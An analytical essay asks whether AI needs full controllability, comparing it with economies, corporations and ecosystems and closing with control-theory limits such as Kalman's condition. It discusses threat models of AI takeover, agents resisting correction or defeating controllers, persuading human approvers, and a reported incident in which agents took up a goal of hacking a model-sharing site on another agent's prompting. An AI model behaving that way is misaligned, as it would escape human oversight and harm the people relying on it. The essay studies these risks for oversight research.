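# Is full controllability a coherent standard for AI? A comparison with economies, ecosystems and medicine

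## What control means and what the economy argument says

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), control is people's ability to make an AI system behave as they want. The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the ability to adjust or halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. Some researchers doubt that people can keep this control as AI becomes more capable. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled" and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. A common reply, the economy argument, is that nobody fully controls the economy, an ecosystem or a human body either, and people live with all of them. The strength of this argument depends on what "control" means, because the word covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others.

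### The feedback loop

A thermostat is one of the simplest examples of control. Someone sets it to 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and if the reading is below the setting, the thermostat switches on the heating. As the air warms, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. This cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is a feedback loop, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of an engineering textbook, describes as the central concept of control.

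The thermostat works without any information about the weather, the insulation or the number of people in the room. It responds only to the error, which is the gap between target and reading, so feedback is useful even where people understand a system poorly. It does not hold the temperature exactly on target, though. Suppose the target is 20 °C, the heater puts out nine units of heat for each degree below it, and the room loses one unit for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. On a 0 °C day the room settles at the temperature T where gain equals loss, 9 × (20 − T) = T, which is 18 °C. Engineers can remove this shortfall by adding a term that sums past errors, but an open window will still push the temperature off target until the loop has had time to respond. Feedback can also make a system unstable, as FBSwiki notes. If the radiators stay hot long after the heating has switched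 off, the room overshoots and then cools too far, and if the response to each error is strong enough, the swings can grow.

### Four meanings of control

The strictest meaning of control is full controllability, the ability to bring a system to any state one chooses. *Clarifying Cognitive Control and the Controllable Connectome* (2018), a neuroscience paper, distinguishes this from control in the thermostat's sense, where feedback only reduces an error. People who ask for prediction and explanation want to know beforehand what a system will do and afterwards why it did it. Steering means keeping a system within an acceptable range by repeated adjustment, without fixing its exact state. Correctability is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to stop, change or withdraw it in time.

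A commuter in heavy traffic has some of these abilities and lacks others. She cannot arrange the surrounding cars as she likes, so she is far from having full controllability of the traffic. She also cannot predict when the van ahead will brake or explain why the queue formed. She can still steer, in the technical sense as well as the literal one, because she watches the gap to the van and slows down when it shrinks. If something goes wrong, she can brake, pull over or leave at the next exit. Other situations leave her with different abilities. On black ice, she may predict exactly where the car will slide but be unable to stop it. In the back of a taxi, she does not steer but can tell the driver to stop. In a long one-way tunnel, she can steer but cannot abandon the trip.

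Researchers have found the same gap between knowledge and control in much larger systems. In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) observed that people build well-controlled cars and aeroplanes but do not understand what governs the control of self-organized networks such as a living cell. Predicting such a network requires its wiring diagram, the equations for its parts and the exact parameters. At the time of their review, maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the potential total. Liu and Barabási nevertheless held that many control problems can be solved without all of these details.

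Definitions of "loss of control" for AI tend to combine different meanings of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which leaves unclear whether a failure of prediction alone would count. The paper also treats a system that actively resists correction as harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable, so it gives correctability separate weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario more narrowly, as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Developers could lose control of a system under the first definition without coming close to a loss of control scenario under the second.

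### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as being in control if they can set goals they can plausibly attain, and achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The definition deliberately excludes outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery, and those that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise. What counts as plausible or reliable depends on the context. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller just wants to arrive, barring something extraordinary.

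They give four requirements for being in control, the most basic of which is the ability to set and change goals. A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight, or cancel the trip after hearing of a storm at the destination. A tourist who insists on the original route may miss the flight and lose the holiday. Control also requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, a general form of the thermostat's cycle. Any of these parts can fail on its own. For example, low sun may blind a truck driver, alcohol may impair his decisions, or his brakes may fail.

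A loop can run faultlessly and still be too weak. Chin and colleagues therefore require what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to meet the disturbances the surroundings produce. A heating system that copes with a mild winter will fail in a blizzard if it cannot produce enough heat, and one that measured the temperature once a year would fail in any weather. Unused capacity does not count, so a powerful boiler whose settings keep it below full power has, in practice, the variety of a weaker one.

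The remaining requirement is alignment, which matters when parts of the system have their own goals. A delivery company needs drivers whose goals agree with its own where the two meet. Suppose it pays a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans the barcode at the address. The scan is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for delivery, so a dishonest driver can earn the bonus by scanning the parcels and keeping them. Tighter rules might prevent this, but they would also give drivers less discretion to deal with a closed road. Chin and colleagues find that such a trade-off between alignment and variety is common where one party works through another, though in some cases alignment requires more variety.

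Chin and colleagues conclude from these requirements that nobody ever has absolute control. No goal is certain, no loop is free of faults, no system has a response to every possible disturbance, and anyone who works through other people gives them some power. The argument is informal, and it refutes a standard of certainty that few people apply to anything. Still, it shifts attention from whether failures occur to whether people can recover from them, as Chin and colleagues intend.

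On this account, control also depends on who holds it and on the level of the goal. The account defines a function *f*(*g*, *s*) for a goal *g* and a system *s* that someone uses to pursue it. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. The same person can get a "yes" for one goal and a "no" for another, even where one goal is part of the other. The delivery company does not control how a driver turns the wheel, but it still gets its parcels delivered. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. Some passengers of the *Titanic* lost control of when they would arrive and with what luggage, but survived and reached America. To answer whether humans are in control, one must therefore specify which humans and what they are supposed to control.

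The economy argument relies most on the framework's distinction between controlling an AI system and controlling the things people care about, such as a steady supply of food. Most writers on loss of control mean losing control of the AI system. But courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence become less able to do justice, even though no AI has taken charge of anything. Conversely, people might keep getting what they need from AI systems they do not control, much as shoppers get bread from a market they do not control.

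Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car suggests that obedience may be worth little. A passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it finds a rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control, it drives to a gym without waiting for an order, on the assumption that a workout would do the passenger good. The passenger has less command over the car in each successive case, but the most literal obedience leaves them stopped in fast traffic.

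Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction has a limit. If an AI could completely undermine human oversight, human institutions would not keep people's goals within reach, however well ordered they were, and people would have to control the AI in order to control everything else.

### AI agents

Worries of that kind centre on AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. For example, an agent asked to book a trip might search for flights, find one sold out and look for another. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no memory of it is not an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes agents from single model calls and fixed scripts by their closed loop with the environment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes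 a human as providing the goals and some oversight but not directing each action. The amount of oversight varies, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes low-autonomy agents as pausing at frequent checkpoints for approval and high-autonomy agents as deciding and executing on their own.

Like a thermostat, the agent gathers information, acts and observes the outcome. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* places goal-directed machines on a spectrum with a thermostat at one end. But a thermostat has only the target that a person gave it, while Chin and colleagues allow that more autonomous AI can set goals as well as help people reach theirs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent.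 Controlling an agent therefore means running one feedback loop around another. Chong, a control engineer whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes the problem as "one of controlling controllers".

### The premises of the economy argument

In full, the economy argument runs as follows.

1. People do not fully control economies, ecosystems or human bodies.
2. People reasonably tolerate this lack of full control.
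3. AI is similar to these systems in the relevant respects.
4. Therefore people need not demand full control of AI.

Premise 1 is true if "control" means full controllability. No government can pick an exact state of the economy, down to each price and each job, and bring it about. The premise is doubtful if "control" means something weaker, since governments adjust taxes and doctors take patients off drugs that harm them. Some theorists would still defend it. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, come very close to what Chin and colleagues call control. This dispute seems to be about the word "control", but the word's meaning also affects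 the argument about AI. Someone who infers that AI needs no steering because nobody has full controllability of the economy has changed the meaning of "control" partway through the argument.

Premise 2 depends largely on the word "reasonably". People may accept only partial control of an economy because that works well enough, or because they have no alternative. The second reason does not easily apply to a technology that people can still decide not to build, or to build differently.

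Premise 3 is the most contentious. Its defenders point to features that AI and markets share. For example, the forum post *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists* calls markets superintelligent because they outproduce unorganized humans. It is not clear that this similarity is relevant. If tolerating markets is reasonable, that is presumably because people can steer them to some degree and recover when they fail, and a system can be highly productive without allowing people to do either.

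Even if all three premises hold, they remove only the demand for full controllability, not the demands for prediction, steering and correctability. They do not show that AI needs no control. If anything, the comparison suggests that it needs some, because people who accept economies and medicines without full control still monitor them and intervene.

Yampolskiy agrees with Chin and colleagues that full control is out of reach, but they draw opposite lessons from this. Yampolskiy keeps the high standard because there is "no such thing as partial safety" where AI could threaten human existence. Chin and colleagues drop it and ask for institutions that can absorb failures and rebuild. The choice between them depends on whether AI's failures would leave people room to recover, and there are three proposed reasons to think that AI agents differ from economies, ecosystems and bodies in this respect.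 First, AI agents may engage in adversarial optimization, a search for actions that succeed by defeating a measure, rule or controller. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought a demon that adapts like a game player was more dangerous than one that strikes at random. Second, AI agents may act faster than their controllers' response time, the time people need to detect a problem, decide what to do and make the remedy take effect. Third, some of the harm may be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it or that undoing it would take far more resources than causing it.

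## Markets and corporations as precedents for AI

Premise 3 of the economy argument, that AI resembles systems people already live with, has serious defenders. They compare AI with markets, bureaucracies, corporations and earlier technologies, and agree that nobody fully controls any of these. But few conclude that AI needs no control, and some use the comparison to argue for closer supervision.

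### Control without a controller

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project distinguishes three orders of control. First-order control keeps a single person or machine working toward its own purpose. Second-order control emerges from the interactions of many such actors, who depend on one another and together produce laws, languages, industries and the price system. Third-order control is public policy, through which people act together to change results they dislike. A landlord who sets a rent that covers her mortgage exercises first-order control. The general level of rents in her city depends on thousands of landlords and tenants, and none of them sets it. If enough residents object, the council may limit increases, which is a slow form of third-order feedback on a system that no one is in charge of.

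Mueller sees AI as a recent form of second-order control, which people have lived with for centuries. He thinks talk of AI getting "out of control" distracts from the people who deploy it, mainly because machines have no values and people must tell them what to pursue. In his view, only something alive, able to preserve and reproduce itself regardless of human will, could have purposes that rival human ones.

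Values in this sense may matter less than Mueller supposes. A guided missile, one of his own examples of first-order control, has no desires and still follows its target. An AI agent can likewise pursue a goal that no person gave it, as the agents that set out to hack Hugging Face did. Mueller also compares an autonomous weapon that kills people unintentionally with a high-speed train that gets out of control, and he holds humans responsible for both. He seems right about blame, but the operator of a runaway train is responsible for it and still cannot stop it. A better ground for tolerance is his observation that computers have an off switch and depend on people to operate, because this concerns whether people can correct them. The off switch helps only while people can tell when to use it and are willing to.

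One meme draws large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as shoggoths, monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that revolted against their creators. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell replies that people have lived among shoggoths since the Industrial Revolution. He takes the idea from a 2010 piece by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman information processors with no human-like purpose, only a drive to expand. Prices condense knowledge that no single mind could hold. A carmaker needs to know the price of a battery, and the battery maker needs to know the price of lithium, but neither needs to know how to mine lithium. Bureaucratic categories similarly condense knowledge about citizens' lives.

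Farrell doubts that machine learning will rise up against people "any more (or any less)" than markets and bureaucracy already have. The "or any less" means that this is not a reassurance. He thinks modern life is impossible without such systems, but he also calls them terrifying, because a person can lose a job or be put in the wrong official category without anyone having wanted it.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi describe prices, official statistics and language models as coarse-grainings, simplified pictures that leave out most details so that people can act on the rest. These omissions can harm people. In nineteenth-century Chicago, buyers in the national grain market relied on a few broad grades instead of inspecting every load. The elevator owners who bought the farmers' grain mixed just enough good grain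 into poor grain to reach a higher grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble fighting a system that looked merely technical. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and over 30 million people starved.

These cases are part of the precedent that the economy argument relies on. Farrell and Shalizi reject the view that large models are becoming agents with their own motives, and they add that markets and bureaucracies also lack intentions. Even if they are right, the famine shows how much harm a system without intentions can do. Their essay also focuses on language models as statistical summaries of text, so it is less clear how far the comparison extends to AI agents, which also take actions.

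### Supervision after approval

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that people invented all three to process more information than one mind can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as pixels, prices or ticked boxes on a form, and finds patterns without identifying their causes. All three are also opaque. Danzig remarks that nobody would need markets if their workings were predictable, so people willingly give up prediction when they use them.

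In his account, how much opacity people should accept depends on their role. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without knowing how it works. A pilot needs far more training, because she shares decisions with the machine. Overseers, whose job is to limit the risk from a whole system, have to understand as much of it as they can. The fact that shoppers are comfortable with prices they cannot explain is therefore poor evidence about how much opacity a financial regulator should accept, let alone an AI regulator.

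Engineers usually test a machine against a specification and then approve it for service. Danzig thinks this is not enough for a system that changes with experience and meets situations nobody foresaw. He proposes treating such a system more like a junior official. A tax office trains and tests a new clerk, but it also starts her on simple returns, audits her decisions, and widens or withdraws her powers according to her record. Intelligent machines would likewise hold their powers conditionally, and their validation would never be complete. In the terms of the previous section, Danzig uses the precedent of bureaucracy to argue for steering and correctability.

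Danzig also notes that methods for controlling markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, often after disasters. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, and new financial rules followed the internet bubble of 2001 and the crisis of 2008. He expects a similar pattern with machines but warns that there will be much less time to respond, and he complains that investment in technology greatly exceeds investment in educating its future regulators. He reports that machines already initiated about three quarters of American stock trades when he wrote, so the stock market is partly an example of AI as well as a precedent for it.

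Danzig was writing about the deep learning of 2022 and deliberately set superintelligent machines aside, noting only that they too would need data. He describes machines that find correlations without understanding causes, which fits an image classifier better than an agent that plans and acts over many steps. The advice about supervision still holds for such agents, because organizations audit clerks even though clerks understand a good deal about causes.

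### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other powerful technologies. They describe a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is known only after someone suspects the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from such failures that institutions will adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, sometimes decades after researchers develop a technique.

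In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so companies, professions and governments have many points at which to intervene. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an agent that needs a bank's approval for each payment will still need it after becoming more intelligent. They therefore think that people can control AI without first aligning its goals with human ones, and that such control does not seem particularly hard. Against phishing, they would rely mainly on email filters and secure browsers, since a model that refused to help with anything a criminal might misuse would be of little use to anyone else.

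This is an argument for a particular way of controlling AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it as much a prescription as a prediction. They do not expect AI's effects to be small or easy to foresee, and they recommend resilience, the capacity to adapt to harms that nobody predicted.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will be adopted slowly and that control will be enough. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two figures measure different uses, and neither measures how often an AI's answer changed a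 treatment.

The two sides agree about control more than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project values auditing and monitoring while AI remains close to human ability, and concedes that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and unagentic. Its objection concerns AI that is much more intelligent than its controllers. It compares this situation to that of an intelligence agency with excellent computer security, which still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for Russia. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin between 2027 and 2035, and thinks control without alignment would fail after that. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the outside limits would remain. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

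Whether outside limits hold depends partly on the people who enforce them. If an agent could talk the bank's staff into approving the payment, their approval would no longer limit it. The case for outside limits therefore depends heavily on another prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasive ability should stop at the human level. According to the critical essay *AI is not normal technology*, evidence is falsifying the prediction.

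The same essay also objects to the choice of precedent. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of arguing that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. Gradual early effects would not show that later effects will also be gradual. The objection is sound against anyone who reasons that way, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. They base their case on the causal chain and the points where people can intervene in it.

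### Putting "corporation" for "AI"

Katja Grace of AI Impacts uses corporations to test the argument that AI threatens human existence. She sets out the argument in three steps, roughly as follows.

1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, each system will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is useful, and training may produce it even when nobody intends it.
2. The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Safe and useful goals are hard to find, harmful goals can be useful for a while, and nobody knows a reliable way to give an AI system a particular goal.
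3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it, either rapidly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. In this version, corporations are goal-directed because goal-directed behavior is profitable. A corporation that aims only at revenue might profit for a time and then use its influence to harm society, and its founders have no sure way to give it a better goal. A large corporation can also do far more than any individual, and it accumulates power and resources. The same three steps therefore imply that corporations will very likely ruin the future. A few details, such as machine-learning training, do not carry over, but Grace considers them inessential. She accepts that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but people do not generally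 consider those problems an existential threat, so the argument seems to prove too much.

One might object that corporations consist of people who can control them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace allows for such differences but says the original argument must then mention them. A repaired version might begin, "If people build systems that are more capable than any human and can act without human cooperation". Corporations do not fit that description, but the person making the argument now has to show that AI systems will. Substituting corporations for AI thus reveals a missing premise but does not show whether it is true. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

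### Limits on corporations

Some defenders of the original argument supply the missing premise by appealing to scale. A corporation employs a small part of humanity, its members agree only partly about values, and it must work hard to coordinate them. It has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. By contrast, the defenders expect AI developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity. This reply is a forecast, so the weakness of a present system does not refute it.

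Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two in more detail. Corporations excel at work that many people can share. Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. But on work that people cannot divide, a corporation does little better than its best member. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest Go player but would probably still have lost to the world champion. A corporation also does not think faster than the people in it.

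The people in a corporation also restrain it. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically, yet even these companies consist of humans who might object to a plan that would kill those humans. A manager who had a rival firm's chief executive murdered might help the company, but would risk prison while others got most of the benefit. Governments, trading partners and other corporations restrain the company from outside, and their people think as fast as the company's own.

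Arbital contrasts all this with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that aims only to produce as many paperclips as possible. It could run many perfectly coordinated copies of itself, improve its own algorithms and act before humans could react. Some of these differences already exist in a milder form. Developers can run many copies of a present AI agent, it can work faster than a person, and it has no employees who might refuse an order. Only a much stronger system could ignore every rival. The milder differences are enough to consider when deciding whether a company should deploy an agent this year, but the case for existential risk depends on the full differences.

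Even for stronger systems, intelligence alone may not bring control. Grace observes that elephants do not rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. These examples suggest that the cleverest party does not always win, but they are weaker evidence about a system that is also fast and easy to copy.

### Values that nobody controls

The economist Robin Hanson uses human history as a whole as the precedent, since each generation differs from the one before and nobody controls how. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people and seize property, and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both differences. He argues that AIs will resemble humans, because designers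 will shape them for human roles and because laws and social incentives will restrain them. He also argues that future humans will become very unlike present ones. Human values have already changed greatly, mostly through competition and economic and technological change rather than reflection, and he expects this to continue. He concludes that the extra fear of AI is a kind of partiality towards one's own group.

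Carlsmith thinks the first half of this argument is too hasty, because a system can learn to perform a human role without acquiring human values, and laws that protect people may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power. He takes the second half more seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. If human values really would drift until the future was worthless by present people's standards, even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to control the drift and no reason to worry less about AI.

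Hanson points out that modern people are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix their values for them. This does not settle the matter, because almost any beings would be glad of the process that gave them their values. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks would have been glad. If Aristotle could have been brought to see that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Carlsmith adds that influencing future values need not mean freezing today's, and he admits some discomfort about controlling what future people will care about.

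A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay points to another part of Hanson's view, that intelligent people could unite against everyone else but do not, because they have different interests and little sense of being a group. AIs might not unite against humans either. This would weaken arguments that treat all AIs as one opponent, including those that assume perfectly coordinated copies, although copies of a single system have more in common than intelligent people do.

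### What a precedent can prove

If people reasonably tolerate the economy, which nobody fully controls, then a system can be tolerable without full control. This doesn't show that every such system is tolerable, so each one has to be judged separately. Nobody fully controls an epidemic either, and nobody infers that epidemics are acceptable. Arbital calls the corresponding inference about AI "precedented therefore harmless".

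Comparisons like Grace's and Hanson's also don't settle what treatment either case deserves. They show only that two cases deserve the same treatment unless someone can find a relevant difference. A person who finds no relevant difference between corporations and AI can worry less about AI or more about corporations. Carlsmith does the latter when he responds to value drift by calling for more control.

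A defender of the economy argument would have to identify what makes markets and corporations tolerable, and then show that AI shares it. The comparisons above suggest four candidates: corporations contain people who can refuse to cooperate, they face rivals and governments of comparable strength, public policy can change the rules they work under, and the methods for supervising them had centuries to develop. AI agents lack the first safeguard, and Danzig expects them to lack the last. Whether they have the other two depends on how people use the agents. For example, an agent that handles a firm's invoices faces the same courts, competitors and auditors as the firm. The precedent becomes weaker if agents also replace the auditors and officials, which is one route to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions.

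### Inherited and introduced systems

People living in market economies today inherited them and could not abolish markets without enormous harm, whereas AI developers choose whether to train and release each new system. This suggests that the economy's shortcomings are a poor excuse for shortcomings in AI.

Markets were once new as well, which complicates the distinction. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who described the birth of the market system as an agony that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth, and who thought no revolution had been less understood, less welcomed or less planned. Danzig observes that people eventually stopped regarding markets and bureaucracies as artificial, and he expects the same to happen with intelligent machines. That is a good reason to distrust unease that comes only from novelty. But his examples of technologies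 that became acceptable through familiarity include nuclear weapons, along with the car and the birth control pill, so growing used to a technology does not mean it has become safe.

Early supporters of commerce also failed to foresee its effects. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter essay that takes up Danzig's comparison, recalls that Montesquieu and others expected commerce to restrain the destructive passions of princes. It did for a time, and bond markets still discipline governments, but according to the essay, the greatest merchants developed the same passions themselves. The essay warns against making the same bet on the rationality of AI, and says autonomous agents could develop a logic that serves neither markets nor states.

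Whether people chose a system affects what they can do about it, but not how much harm it can do. Someone who inherits an economy can reform it, while someone deciding whether to release an AI agent can also wait, restrict its access or build a different one. Companies seldom make this choice free of pressure, because a competitor may go ahead if they hold back, and delay has drawbacks of its own. These pressures are reasons for or against a particular release, but the fact that nobody controls the economy is not.

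Parts of an inherited economy are new too. Before 2008, financial firms sold derivatives based on subprime mortgages. Danzig recounts that many people later blamed the opacity of these products for misleading investors. The fact that nobody fully controls the economy would have been a poor defence of them. A new AI agent is more like one of these products than like the economy, because someone decides to add it to a system that others already depend on. If it becomes indispensable, the next generation will inherit it, and withdrawing it will be much harder than declining to introduce it would have been.

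## Mathematical limits on full control

Premise 1 of the economy argument is that nobody fully controls an economy, an ecosystem or a human body. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave an exact test for full control in the strictest sense, which shows how much such control would require. Cyberneticists and computer scientists have found other limits on control, and some writers infer from them that people cannot control advanced AI at all.

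### Kalman's condition

Suppose that *N* numbers describe the state of a system, such as the temperatures of *N* rooms. In the simplest models the state changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

where *x* is the list of *N* numbers and *u* is the list of inputs, which a controller can vary over time. The matrix *A* records how strongly each part affects itself and the others, and *B* records which parts each input acts on. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs will take it from any initial state to any final state in finite time. Kalman proved that such inputs exist exactly when the matrix

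(*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*)

has rank *N*, which means that its columns point in *N* independent directions. The columns of *B* are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of *AB* are the directions in which the system passes those pushes on, and the later columns continue the chain.

Take two identical tanks of water whose heaters share one dial, so that both always receive the same power. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the number of degrees by which each tank is warmer than the air. Each changes at a rate *a* times its own value, plus the heating:

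d*x*₁/d*t* = *ax*₁ + *u*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *ax*₂ + *u*

Here *B* is the column (1, 1) and *AB* is the column (*a*, *a*). Because *AB* is a multiple of *B*, the rank is 1 instead of 2 and the system is not controllable. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels *u*, so the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ changes at a rate of *a* times its own value. Someone at the dial can raise or lower the average temperature but cannot influence the difference.

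Hot water cools, so *a* is negative. If it is −0.1 per hour and the tanks start 20 degrees apart, they will be about 7 degrees apart after ten hours and 1 degree apart after thirty. The difference shrinks on its own, so nobody needs to control it. If *a* were positive, the difference would grow. For example, a borrower who has two loans at the same interest rate and must always pay the same amount on each cannot stop the gap between the debts from widening.

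The tanks and the loans fail Kalman's condition in the same way, but only the loans grow unchecked. Engineers call a system stabilizable if everything the inputs cannot influence dies away by itself. The tanks are stabilizable, so they can be safe without being fully controllable. The danger of an uncontrollable system therefore depends on how the part that the inputs cannot influence behaves when left alone.

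### Targets and instruments

A related condition in economics is Tinbergen's rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. A government that wants to hit several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. A central bank that has targets for both inflation and the exchange rate, but can set only one interest rate, has two equations to satisfy and one variable to adjust. It may be able to reach its inflation target, but the same interest rate will usually give the wrong exchange rate.

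Kalman's condition can be easier to meet, because a controller can vary one input over time. A driver on a straight road can use the pedals to pass the 100-metre mark at 50 km/h, so a single force sets both her position and her speed. But she cannot stay at the 100-metre mark while travelling at 50 km/h. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues explain in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012) that a controllable system can reach any state but may then move away from it. To hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities, which is Tinbergen's rule in engineering terms.

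Governments mostly want to hold things steady, so Tinbergen's rule is the more relevant of the two. A government with five instruments cannot control millions of separate prices, but it may have enough to manage five targets that voters care about, such as inflation and unemployment.

### How many parts someone would have to drive

In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many nodes of a real network would need separate inputs for the whole network to be controllable. Researchers rarely know the strength of every connection, so Liu and his colleagues used only the wiring to find a number of inputs that would suffice for almost any strengths.

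One input is often too few, for the same reason as with the tanks. If one node feeds three others, driving it sends related signals to all three, so the input cannot control some of the differences between them. Full control requires driving the first node and two of the others. For larger networks, Liu and colleagues used maximum matching, which selects as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node without a selected link pointing at it needs its own input.

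| Network | Nodes | Share that needs its own input |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger of two maps) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% |
| Contacts within a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that gene networks tended to need many inputs and social networks few. They had expected roughly the reverse, since the function of gene networks is to control the cell. The nodes that needed inputs tended not to be the best-connected ones. Sparse networks whose nodes had very uneven numbers of links needed the most inputs.

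Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to an assumption behind it. Unless the data include a link from a node to itself, the model assumes that the node keeps its value forever when nothing acts on it. Real nodes seldom behave like this, since animals die, molecules break down and neurons return to their resting activity. If every node decays at a different rate, a single input connected to the right nodes can control almost any network. By this calculation, the yeast network needs one input instead of more than four thousand.

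They call the conclusion that someone could control a cell or a food web from one input "neither reasonable nor practical" and take it as a sign that the test is the wrong one for such networks. Gates and Rocha reached a similar conclusion in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (2016). They studied models of fruit fly development, yeast cell division and flower formation, and found that methods based on wiring alone sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many variables someone must control. The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence about how hard it is to control an economy or a cell.

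### The energy that control needs

Kalman's yes-or-no test does not measure how hard a system is to control. Suppose one of the tanks cools at 10% per hour and the other at 11%. The two columns of Kalman's matrix now point in slightly different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. But to make one tank hotter than the other, the operator would have to exploit that slight difference in cooling with large swings of heating and refrigeration. Control theorists measure this effort as energy, the square of the input added up over time. When the two rates are close, making the gap between them ten times smaller multiplies the energy needed for a given temperature difference by about a hundred.

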